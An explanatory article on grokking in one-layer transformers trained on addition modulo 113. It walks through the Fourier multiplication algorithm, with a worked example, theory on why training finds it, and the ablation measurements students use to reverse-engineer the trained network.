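# Grokked modular addition networks as exercises in reverse engineering

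## The task, the network and delayed generalisation

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. A small neural network can learn it from examples. The network soon gets every sum in its training data right but fails on most others. After thousands more rounds of training, it fairly abruptly starts getting the unseen sums right as well. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Grokked networks have become a standard object of study in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computation its weights carry out. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out in detail how one such network adds, and students of the field now repeat that work as an exercise.

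### Addition on a clock face

Five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 8 + 5 = 13, and 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. The divisor, here 12, is called the modulus and is usually written p. The calculation is written (8 + 5) mod 12 = 1. The same method works with other moduli. On a dial with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, moving 50 places on from 100 passes the top once and ends at 37.

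Both inputs and the answer are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, so a table with p rows and p columns contains every case of addition modulo p. Nanda and colleagues used the prime p = 113, which most teaching material has kept and which gives a table of 12,769 cells. Researchers train a network on some of the cells and test whether it can fill in the rest.

The network receives each number as a separate symbol with no internal structure, so the input doesn't show that 41 is next to 40 or that 100 is larger than 50. It can learn such relations only from the sums it is trained on.

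In the standard version, the input is a sequence of three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of the 12,769 pairs, about 3,830, and used the remaining 8,940 or so as the test set. The test set therefore contains every sum the network was not trained on, so test accuracy has no sampling error.

### The parts of the network

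The network is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with only one layer. It processes a pair of numbers in four steps.

The first is the embedding. For each token the network stores a list of 128 numbers, which is the only information the later parts receive about the token itself. A second list of 128 numbers, added to the first, marks whether the token comes first, second or third. Both lists start out random, and training adjusts them.

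The network then applies four attention heads. Up to this point it has handled a, b and the equals sign separately, and attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each head assigns every position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and copies a weighted average of the information there, compressed to 32 numbers, to the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues found that the heads give the equals sign itself between 0.1% and 0.4% of the weight on average, so each head divides nearly all its weight between a and b, in proportions that depend on the values of a and b.

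The third step is the MLP layer, which has 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers now held at the equals sign, adds a constant, and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Finally, two matrices turn the 512 neuron outputs into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

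Transformers also contain skip connections, which add the input of each layer to its output. The one around the MLP layer turns out to matter little here. When Nanda and colleagues set it to zero, accuracy did not change, and the network's error rose only from one tiny value to another. Almost everything that reaches the logits therefore passes through the neurons, and to a good approximation

logits ≈ W_U · W_out · ReLU(W_in · x),

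where x is the list of 128 numbers after attention (the formula leaves out the neurons' constants), W_in holds the weights into the neurons, and W_out and W_U are the two output matrices. The attention heads are a different matter: removing them pushes the error far above that of random guessing. Nanda and colleagues also left out LayerNorm, a rescaling step found in most transformers, which makes the weights easier to read.

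The sizes given above imply about 227,000 adjustable weights. This is far fewer than a language model has, but it is about sixty per training example, which is ample for memorising each example individually.

### Loss, weight decay and checkpoints

Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong the network is. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum turns the logits into probabilities. The loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 candidates has a loss of ln 113, about 4.73, and one that is certain of the right answer has a loss of zero. The finished network of Nanda and colleagues has a test loss of about 0.00000024.

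An epoch is one pass through the training data. In this set-up the network processes all 3,830 training pairs at once, so each epoch adjusts the weights once, in the direction that lowers the loss. The standard run lasts 40,000 epochs.

In addition to the adjustments that reduce the loss, weight decay shrinks each weight by a small fixed proportion at every update, regardless of the examples. With the standard settings (a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1), the proportion is 0.1% per epoch, so a weight that receives no other adjustment halves in about 700 epochs. A weight stays large only if the adjustments that reduce the loss keep restoring its size. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, which engineers use to steer a network towards simpler solutions and away from memorising its data.

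A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment in training. After the run, a researcher can use checkpoints to examine the network as it was at epoch 1,000 or 5,000, when its later behaviour was still unknown.

### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), most of them at OpenAI, first described the effect in *Grokking*. They were training small transformers on tables of this kind, including addition and division modulo 97 and the composition of permutations. The discovery was partly an accident. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports Alethea Power's account, given at a conference in September 2022, that a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. By the time the others noticed, a network that had at first only memorised its examples was answering unseen ones correctly. The team took the name from the science-fiction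 writer Robert A. Heinlein, who coined "grok" for a very deep kind of understanding.

Their best-known example is division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. Training accuracy became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling again. An engineer would normally have stopped the run early, because rising test loss is the textbook sign of overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples at the expense of its performance on other examples.

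The curve that students now meet first comes from the modulus-113 network, which Nanda and colleagues trained from five random starting points, or seeds. In all five runs the network had finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, with training accuracy at 100% and test accuracy still low. Both accuracies then stayed almost level for thousands of epochs. Around epoch 10,000 test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%, at a somewhat different time in each run. Measurements taken inside the network show that it was changing during the flat stretch, although the accuracy curves suggest that nothing happened until the sudden rise.

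The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising as the defining feature of grokking, and warns against using the term for every late improvement in a test curve. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) measure this delay as the number of steps between training accuracy first reaching 99% and test accuracy first doing so. In one network trained on addition modulo 97, training accuracy reached 99% at step 1,000 and test accuracy at step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps.

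In Manir and Rupa's example, test accuracy stayed at about 19.9% before the network generalised. They describe this as near chance, but a random guess among 97 answers is right about 1% of the time. The higher accuracy probably comes from memorisation. Their network adds the embeddings of a and b at the start, so it cannot distinguish a + b from b + a. With a fifth of the table in the training set, about a fifth of the test sums are training sums with the two numbers swapped, and a network that had only memorised the training set would get those right.

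### When the delay appears

Grokking depends on the amount of training data, the modulus and the weight decay. With p = 113, Nanda and colleagues saw delayed generalisation when they trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. At 60% or more the network generalised at once, and at 10% or 20% it had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. The modulus matters because it sets the number of possible pairs. With p = 401, training on 30% of the pairs gave the network far more examples, and it generalised immediately. With p = 53 it never generalised under the standard weight decay of 1, and grokked only when they raised the weight decay to 5.

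The role of weight decay in grokking is not fully settled. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed for generalisation compared with most other techniques they tried. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without some form of regularisation, and took longer to grok with less weight decay. Yet Power and colleagues produced their division curve with no weight decay, to show how late generalisation can begin. Part of the disagreement may come from the length of training, because a run of 40,000 epochs would end well before a jump at step 100,000. Nanda and colleagues also conjecture that instabilities in the training procedure can act as regularisation when no other form is present. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) quantifies grokking without weight decay in a simplified model. Weight decay is best regarded as a necessary part of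 the training setup for the modulus-113 network, rather than as the cause of grokking in general.

Too much weight decay can also prevent grokking, though the upper limit is unclear. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026), the share of runs that grokked rose from 20% to 90% as weight decay increased, then fell to zero. Manir and Rupa also report a narrow workable range, and in one of their set-ups strong weight decay kept the network from memorising the training data. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) repeated the first paper's measurement with every network trained from scratch. All twelve runs grokked at each of the two higher settings, so the fall to zero probably resulted from the earlier training procedure.

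The delay also varies with the random seed. Manir and Rupa trained the same two-layer network from five seeds. Four grokked after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not grokked by step 400,000. A single training curve is therefore weak evidence about how long grokking takes.

Delayed generalisation also occurs outside transformers and arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced weaker versions of the effect with images, film reviews and molecules. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that it occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and showed that changing the training settings can lengthen the delay or remove it.

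### Why teachers use this network

The modulus-113 network is useful for teaching because it is small enough to examine completely. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, aptly liken modular addition to the fruit fly of biology, since one can train many such networks with little computing and map each in full. *Grokking on modular addition*, a public reproduction of the standard run, gives a training time of about 21 minutes on one data-centre graphics chip, or roughly three hours on an ordinary processor. Every possible input fits in one batch, so a student who believes that a certain neuron responds to a certain pattern can check all 12,769 cases, whereas a student of a language model would have to settle for a sample. The correct sum for every pair is known, and students can compare their findings with an account, published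 in 2023, of how the network computes it using sines and cosines. The material has accordingly entered university teaching, for example in Kolber's (2025) Heidelberg lecture slides, *Grokking*, and is an optional track in ARENA, a practical course for people entering AI safety research. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, worked through that track with a partner after finishing most of the course and found it harder than the rest.

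## How rotating around a circle adds two numbers

The published account of the modulus-113 network describes a version of addition on a clock face. A hand turns a places and then b places, and sines and cosines record where it points. Testing whether a particular network adds this way takes experiments on its weights, but anyone can check the method itself on paper with school trigonometry.

### Waves and circles

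A function on the numbers 0 to p − 1 is a list of p values, such as the 113 weights that connect the possible inputs to one neuron. Any such list is a sum of waves. A wave of frequency k completes k full cycles as n runs from 0 to p, and its values are cos(w_k n) or sin(w_k n), where w_k = 2πk/p. For an odd p, one constant list, (p − 1)/2 cosines and (p − 1)/2 sines form the Fourier basis, which has as many waves as the list has values. Higher frequencies are redundant because, at whole numbers, the cosine of frequency p − k has the same values as the cosine of frequency k, and the sine differs only in sign. A modulus of 7 therefore has three distinct nonzero frequencies, and a modulus of 113 has 56.

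If one multiplies two different waves of the basis entry by entry and adds up the products, the total is always zero. One can therefore measure how much of a wave a list contains, without interference from the others, by multiplying the list by that wave and adding up. Doing this for every wave is the discrete Fourier transform. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, then combine the sine and cosine of each frequency into a single shifted wave:

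x · cos(w_k n) + y · sin(w_k n) = R · cos(w_k n + φ),

where the magnitude R is √(x² + y²) and the phase φ slides the wave to the left or right.

The same pair also places each number n on a circle, at the point (cos(w_k n), sin(w_k n)). Since cos² + sin² = 1, every point lies at distance 1 from the centre, and each step from n to n + 1 turns the point by the angle w_k. In the network, the embedding of n contains cos(w_k n) times one fixed vector of 128 numbers plus sin(w_k n) times another. These two vectors span the plane of the circle, and if they are perpendicular and have equal magnitude, the numbers lie on an exact circle in that plane.

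Frequency 1 places the numbers in order round the circle, as on a clock face. Frequency k takes them round the circle k times. When p is prime, no two numbers land on the same spot, so every frequency has the same p positions in a different order. With p = 113 and k = 14, neighbours on the circle are numbers 8 apart, because 14 × 8 = 112, one position short of a full turn. When the modulus is not prime, numbers can share a position, as 0, 4 and 8 do with p = 12 and k = 3.

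### The four steps

Nanda and colleagues call the method Fourier multiplication. For each of a few frequencies k, the embedding first looks up cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b).

The second step finds where the hand points after both turns. Write A for the angle w_k a and B for the angle w_k b, so that A + B is w_k(a + b). The angle-addition identities then give

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

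sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

(The paper's summary of the algorithm misprints the first of these identities, with cos A in place of cos B.) Taking the remainder needs no extra work, because the angles for a + b and a + b − p differ by w_k p = 2πk, a whole number of turns, and so give the same point on the circle. Adding the angles is the only step that multiplies a value computed from a by a value computed from b. A ReLU layer has no multiplication operation, so it has to approximate this step.

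In the third step the network compares that point with the position of every candidate answer c:

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c)

The result is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. For each candidate c, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants, so the output weights can store them and the network can make the comparison with just a weighted sum.

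Finally, the network adds up the scores from its key frequencies:

logit(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

where the positive number α_k sets the strength of each wave. A reader who knows complex numbers can shorten the first three steps, as Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) do in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. Multiplying complex numbers of length 1 adds their angles, so the score is the real part of e^(i w_k a) · e^(i w_k b) · e^(−i w_k c).

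### A case worked by hand

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the answer is 2. At frequency 1 each place on the dial is a turn of 360/7, about 51.4 degrees, which puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. The look-up gives

cos(w₁ · 5) = −0.223 and sin(w₁ · 5) = −0.975,

cos(w₁ · 4) = −0.901 and sin(w₁ · 4) = −0.434.

The identities then give

cos(w₁ · 9) = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.22,

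sin(w₁ · 9) = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975.

The two turns add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, so they end at (−0.22, 0.975), the point for the number 2. To score the candidate 3, which has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, the third step computes (−0.22)(−0.901) + (0.975)(0.434) = 0.62. The table gives the scores of all seven candidates at each frequency, and their sums when every wave has strength 1.

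| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
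| Lead of 2 over its nearest rival | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.60 | 3.50 |

Any one frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, which scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Those are 1 and 3 at frequency 1, 5 and 6 at frequency 2, and 0 and 4 at frequency 3, so adding a second frequency lowers the scores of the candidates that came close at the first and widens the lead to 1.60. With all three frequencies, the lead is 3.50. If these sums were used directly as logits, the probability of the right answer would be 31% with one frequency, 59% with two and 85% with three.

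In the last column every wrong answer scores exactly −0.50, and the same holds for any odd prime p. For a wrong answer at a distance d from the right one, the values cos(2πkd/p) for k = 0 to p − 1 are the horizontal coordinates of points spaced evenly around the circle, so they add up to zero. Removing the k = 0 term, which is 1, leaves −1. The remaining terms come in equal pairs, k and p − k, so taking one term from each pair gives a sum of −1/2. With the full set of frequencies, the only peak is therefore at the right answer.

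### Why a modulus of 113 needs several frequencies

On a dial with 113 positions, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart. A single frequency therefore gives the right answer a lead of only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. Switching to another frequency doesn't help, because every frequency uses the same 113 positions. At strength 1, the right answer and the two next-best answers would each have a probability of about 1.9%. A lead of 10 would make the right answer about 22,000 times as probable as the next-best answer, but the network would have to scale the wave up by a factor of about 6,500, and weight decay penalizes such large weights.

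Combining frequencies is much more efficient. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with their network's frequencies. At k = 14, candidates 8 places from the right answer score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, but at k = 35 the same candidates score −0.990. Candidates 16 places away score high at both frequencies, with 0.994 and 0.961, but at k = 52 they score −0.65 (the paper prints −0.56), which reduces their total. The waves all peak together at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere, which physicists call interference.

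Their main network uses five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and four networks trained from other seeds each use three or four. When the five waves have equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, still those 16 places away, score 2.59. This lead of 2.41 is more than 1,500 times the lead from a single wave, and making each wave about four times as strong raises it to 10. Pearce and colleagues give the same explanation for why their modulus-67 network uses four frequencies (4, 5, 7 and 26), which is that combining several waves lowers the loss without larger weights.

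All 56 frequencies would do better, with a lead of 56.5. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used the full set to write down the weights of a network that adds, without training it. The network's neurons also produce unwanted waves, and Gromov gave these random phases so that they cancel. Both the cancellation and the network's accuracy improve with width.

### Why training arrives at this method

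A network can add with waves, but that does not explain why training would find this solution, since others exist. Morwani and colleagues construct a network that works as a plain look-up table. It uses two neurons for each cell of the addition table, and they respond only to that pair of inputs. Such a network would need 25,538 neurons for p = 113, and its weights do not concentrate on any particular frequency.

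Their explanation for why training favours waves is based on the margin, which is the right answer's smallest lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer across all pairs of inputs. Scaling up all the weights increases the margin, so networks can be compared fairly only if their weights have the same total size. The question is then which of these networks has the largest margin.

Morwani and colleagues analyzed a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron has a list of weights u for the first number, a list v for the second, and a list w for the outputs. It computes (u_a + v_b)² and adds w_c times the result to the logit of c. They proved that if such a network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the largest possible margin, the three weight lists of each active neuron are cosines of the same frequency, and the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies also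 occurs in at least one neuron.

The first property follows from a formula for what a neuron adds to the average lead over the wrong answers. This contribution is proportional to a sum over frequencies, in which each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in u, v and w. The neuron's size limits the sum of the squared strengths. If a neuron splits that sum equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product falls to about 0.35 of its former value. The two together give 0.71 of what a single frequency would have given, so a neuron contributes more by using only one. The second property holds because a network with the largest margin gives every wrong answer the same score, as in the last column of the table above, and scores that are flat except for one spike contain every frequency.

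The connection to training comes from an earlier theorem by Colin Wei and others. When training includes a penalty on the size of the weights, the margin of the best possible network, relative to its size, approaches the maximum as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

These results rest on several assumptions that the modulus-113 transformer does not meet:

- The neurons square their input, whereas the transformer uses ReLU, and the model has no attention.
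- The network trains on all p² pairs. The theorem therefore has no unseen examples to deal with, and it cannot explain the delay in grokking.
- The result concerns the best network under a vanishing penalty. Gradient descent might not reach that network, and the weight decay in the standard run is not close to zero.
- The penalty adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay works with squares. He and colleagues call this choice non-standard.

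Morwani and colleagues tested how much these assumptions matter by training networks of 500 neurons with p = 71. In the network with squaring neurons and the special penalty, almost every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and the margin approached the predicted maximum. In the network with ReLU and an ordinary squared penalty, the dominant frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the strength of a neuron's input weights. Both networks used all frequencies about equally. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k numbers by replacing the square with a k-th power. The network they trained to add four numbers modulo 47 also used every frequency, and each neuron specialised in one.

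The transformers of Nanda and colleagues do not fit the second property, since they use three to five of the 56 frequencies. They have 512 neurons and the theorem requires 448, so a shortage of neurons cannot be the reason. The type of penalty may explain the mismatch. When a network's output grows faster than the square of its weights, as it does in a transformer that passes its input through several layers of weights, a penalty on squared weights is smaller for a few strong waves than for many weak ones. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it.

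A penalty isn't always necessary either. Gromov trained a two-layer network by plain gradient descent, with a squared-error loss and no weight decay. It still grokked, and its weights were close to the cosines he had written down by hand. The theorem on vanishing penalties does not cover that case, so margin maximisation is at best one of several ways to reach the same solution.

Other researchers have therefore studied training itself. In 2025, *Alternating Gradient Flows* still described a precise explanation of how these waves emerge as an open problem. He et al. followed each neuron from small random weights, again with squaring neurons and the full addition table. While the weights are small, lowering the usual loss amounts to increasing the right answer's lead over the average candidate, which connects their analysis to the margin argument. Each frequency in a neuron grows independently,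 and larger ones grow faster. The frequency that starts strongest and with its phases best aligned soon dominates. So the random initial weights determine which frequency each neuron learns, which helps explain why different seeds give different key frequencies.

He and colleagues assume the Fourier basis from the start, whereas *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the training data. Increasing a by one moves every answer one place along, and the waves of the Fourier basis are the patterns that such a shift leaves unchanged except for their phase. Early in training, the gradient is built from these shifts, so it acts on each frequency separately. A neuron then survives only if one of its frequencies grows faster than weight decay shrinks it. This derivation also assumes a two-layer network with small initial weights, and it describes only early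 training.

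## How students recover the algorithm from a trained network

Students start with a network that has finished grokking and derive a short formula that reproduces its logits. They find which frequencies the network uses, which neurons carry them and how the output weights combine them, then test whether anything else in the network matters. Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence that their network adds by rotating around a circle, and students make much the same measurements in the teaching notebooks.

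### What the student is given

Neel Nanda, the paper's first author, works through the exercise on video with co-author Jess Smith in *A Walkthrough of Reverse-Engineering Modular Addition* (2023). Its three parts cover training the network, the Fourier multiplication algorithm and why the network groks. The two start from scratch, defining the task, building the model and training it. Nanda also published a notebook, which mixes text with code the reader can run. ARENA's notebook 1.5.2, on grokking and modular arithmetic, covers the same ground as a series of exercises, and *The most complex model we actually understand* credits its code to both notebooks.

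ARENA students don't have to train the network. *Capstone*, from arena-in-12-weeks, a third-party study plan for the course, lists three parts of the notebook: periodicity and the Fourier basis, circuit and feature analysis, and analysis during training. It treats the first two as core work and the third, in which students replay saved checkpoints, as an extra.

Balcells published a full set of solutions. The code downloads a file with the loss curves and a checkpoint from every hundredth epoch, then loads the checkpoint from epoch 40,000. The network appears to be the one in the paper, because it has the same five key frequencies and the same number of neurons tuned to them. In the first two parts, students write much of the analysis code themselves, including the functions that find each neuron's frequency and remove chosen waves from the logits. The third part has far fewer exercises and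 long stretches of ready-made code, most of which Balcells attributes to Nanda.

### Turning activations into pictures

The student first runs all 12,769 input pairs through the network in one batch and stores every intermediate value. Balcells did this with TransformerLens, a library for examining transformers. For each pair, the stored values include the output of each of the 512 neurons and the weight each attention head gave to the input a. The student also records the loss over all pairs, about 2 × 10⁻⁷, as a baseline for later tests. A loss this small is close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, so the code computes it with a high-precision function.

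The student then cuts the list into 113 rows of 113, leaving the values unchanged. Because the list runs through every b for a = 0, then every b for a = 1, and so on, the neuron's output for the pair (a, b) ends up in row a, column b. For example, the output for (100, 50) moves from position 11,350 in the list to row 100, column 50, counting from zero. The student can then plot the grid with colours for high and low values.

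Balcells found this rearrangement the most interesting leap in the exercise, and hard to grasp. The difficulty is understandable, because a batch normally holds unrelated examples in arbitrary order, and programmers learn to ignore that order. Here the batch contains every possible input exactly once, so an example's position can identify the two numbers being added.

The grids have stripes. A quantity that depended only on a would produce bands parallel to one side, and one that depended only on the sum would produce diagonal stripes, because cells with the same sum lie on a diagonal. The neurons show a mixture, a woven pattern that repeats in both directions. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, neuron 0 completes 42 cycles as either input goes from 0 to 112, or one cycle every 2.7 numbers. The attention weights of head 0 complete 35 cycles.

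The weights show the same regularity, but students have to read them by column, which is unfamiliar. The embedding is a table with 128 columns and a row for each of the 113 numbers. Balcells expected to plot rows, since row 5 is the list of values that represents the number 5, and found plotting columns counterintuitive. Although a single row shows nothing periodic, a column shows how one entry in these lists changes as the number goes from 0 to 112, and that curve is a wave.

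Principal component analysis can hide the embeddings' circular structure from students at this stage. The method finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most, and researchers often use it to plot data in two dimensions. *Grokking on modular addition* plotted the 113 embeddings this way and found a shapeless blob that looked the same before and after grokking. That network uses four frequencies of similar strength, so it has four circles in four different planes, and the best two-dimensional view captures only 30% of the variance. When the reproduction projected the embeddings onto the plane of one frequency at a time, all four circles appeared.

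*Deconstructing Grokking*, a learner's account of a similar replication, reports a clear circle in the two-dimensional view, with neighbouring numbers such as 5 and 6 side by side. A circle can appear there if one frequency dominates, but neighbouring numbers sit side by side only at frequency 1, and the frequencies the account later removes are 12, 14 and 19. At frequency 12, the numbers 5 and 6 are 38 degrees apart.

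Nanda and colleagues present this periodic structure as their first line of evidence and call it only suggestive, since a component can contain a pattern that the network doesn't use.

### Finding the key frequencies

To measure the stripes in the embedding, the student takes the Fourier transform of each column and adds the squares of the results over all 128 columns, which leaves one number per wave. Nanda and colleagues found that six of the 56 frequencies stand out in the embedding, but that the later parts of the network make significant use of only five, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Because a frequency like the sixth can be present in the weights and still have almost no effect on the answer, the student cannot stop at the embedding.

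Because each activation forms a 113 by 113 grid, students use a two-dimensional transform. Each of its building blocks is a grid made by multiplying a basis wave for a by a basis wave for b in every cell. With 113 waves for each input, there are 12,769 building blocks, as many as there are cells. To measure how much of a building block an activation contains, students multiply the two grids cell by cell and add up the products.

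In the notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, Feucht describes being "hung up" on the two-dimensional transform until reading the paper's code. The code writes out each building block as a product of two waves and projects the activations onto it, as described above, instead of calling the standard library routine. The standard routine gives equivalent information, but as complex numbers, which the student then has to match to the right sines and cosines.

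Each frequency k has nine building blocks, which Balcells arranges in a three-by-three table:

| | 1 | cos(w_k a) | sin(w_k a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | constant | cos(w_k a) | sin(w_k a) |
| **cos(w_k b)** | cos(w_k b) | cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b) | sin(w_k a) cos(w_k b) |
| **sin(w_k b)** | sin(w_k b) | cos(w_k a) sin(w_k b) | sin(w_k a) sin(w_k b) |

The constant term is the same for every frequency, and subtracting each neuron's average removes it. Of the other eight terms, four are waves in one input alone and four are products of a wave in a and a wave in b. The angle-addition identities require these products. For each neuron, the student adds up the squares of the eight coefficients at each frequency and divides by the total over all frequencies. The frequency with the largest share is the neuron's frequency, and that share is its fraction of variance explained (FVE).

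In the network of Nanda and colleagues, a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in each of 433 of the 512 neurons. This is very unlikely to arise by chance, because a frequency's eight building blocks, out of 12,768, would hold about 0.06% of the variance of a grid of random numbers. The 85% cut-off is not critical, because Balcells found that the neurons in the five groups have 93% to 100% of their variance at their own frequency.

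The remaining 79 neurons respond to the same frequencies less cleanly. They seem to have a positive output on every input, so ReLU passes on their weighted sums unchanged. These neurons contribute a little. When Balcells kept the 433 tuned neurons at their own frequencies and dropped the other 79, the loss rose from 0.19 millionths to 1.1 millionths, which is still tiny.

The attention heads have a similar structure. The weight a head gives to a is close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Each head uses one frequency (35, 42, 52 and 42 for heads 0 to 3), and the formula explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in the weights. Heads 0 and 2 multiply these weights by information at the same frequency, which gives some of the products the algorithm needs. The patterns of heads 1 and 3 are almost exact opposites, so their variations cancel and together they strengthen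 the waves from the embedding. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this compensates for weight decay, which keeps the embedding small. The single-frequency structure of heads and neurons is their third line of evidence, and their second concerns the weights from the neurons to the answer.

### Reading the output weights

No nonlinear step lies between the two output matrices, so the student can multiply them into a single table of 113 rows and 512 columns, called the neuron-logit map. Each column shows how much one neuron adds to each candidate answer's logit per unit of the neuron's output. A column is therefore a function of the candidate c, and the student can take its Fourier transform.

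Only ten waves have any appreciable size in the result, the cosine and sine of each of the five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues used this map to identify the key frequencies of their other networks. Balcells had found the same five frequencies in an independent measurement of the neurons' activations.

Each of the ten waves has a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron, measuring how strongly each neuron contributes to that wave. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the map from these waves and lists. The difference between the rebuilt map and the original was less than 0.55% of the original's size, where size means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The map therefore has approximately rank 10, which means that only ten weighted sums of the neurons' outputs have any real influence on the answer. The student can study these ten numbers per input instead of 512.

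The algorithm predicts what these ten numbers should be. For frequency 14, the weighted sum that feeds the cosine wave should be proportional to cos(w₁₄(a + b)). Nanda and colleagues computed it for every pair and applied the two-dimensional transform. The two largest terms were

44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b).

The angle-addition identity requires two coefficients of equal magnitude and opposite sign, and these come close. A single wave, 44.1 cos(w₁₄(a + b)), explains 93.2% of the variance. Across all ten sums, the fraction ranges from 93.2% to 98.2%.

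Feucht would have preferred to see the ten grids before the table of coefficients. If the neurons compute the sum, then pairs such as (8, 0) and (4, 4) should give the same value, and the grids should have diagonal stripes. This is a good suggestion because a student can check for diagonal stripes by eye without knowing any Fourier analysis.

The output weights then compare the sum with each candidate c, using the identity from the previous section that adds a cosine product and a sine product. Both students misstate this identity. Balcells writes a minus sign between the two products, and Feucht leaves out the sine product. For 100 + 50, where the answer is 37, Balcells's version would peak at 76, which is −37 modulo 113. Feucht's would give 37 and 76 equal scores. These errors don't affect the measurements, but they show why the network needs two directions for each frequency.

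If the algorithm is right, the logits should be a weighted sum of five waves. Nanda and colleagues fitted the formula from the previous section to all 1,442,897 logits, one for each combination of a, b and c, adjusting only the five strengths α_k. The formula explained 95% of the variance. Its logits also gave a lower test loss than the network's own, 0.047 millionths compared with 0.24 millionths, so the 5% that the formula misses doesn't help the network on unseen pairs.

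### Removing frequencies and keeping only them

A formula can fit a network's activations without describing how the network gets its answers, so for their fourth line of evidence Nanda and colleagues intervened in the computation. They took the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logits, set one frequency at a time to zero, and measured the loss. The loss rose significantly when they removed any of the five key frequencies and did not rise for any of the other 51.

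They also ran the opposite test, setting everything except the key frequencies to zero. This left 40 of the 12,769 components, eight for each key frequency, and the loss fell by 70%.

Each test covers a weakness in the other. If a network used both the waves and a leftover memory of its training examples, removing the waves would still do damage, so the first test could not rule out the memory. Keeping only the waves does rule it out, at least for the finished network, because performance survives without anything else. The second test cannot show that every key frequency matters, though, because the network would also work well if a student kept 20 frequencies, 15 of them useless. Keeping a set of components also proves little if the set contains nearly everything, and arena-in-12-weeks advises students to report how much the retained part accounts for. Here the 40 components are 0.3% of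 the total by number, but they hold most of the variance in the logits.

Nanda and colleagues applied similar tests to other parts of the network. The table gives the loss after each change.

| Change to the network | Loss, in millionths |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| Replace the 433 tuned neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.25 |
| Replace the nonlinear step in the attention weights with a straight line | 0.21 |
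| Keep only the ten directions that the neuron-logit map reads | 0.12 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.072 |
| Keep only the waves of a + b at key frequencies in the neurons | 0.055 |
| Remove the ten directions that the neuron-logit map reads | 5,270,000 |

The last figure, a loss of 5.27, is worse than the 4.73 of random guessing. After the removal, only noise remains, and it favours wrong answers.

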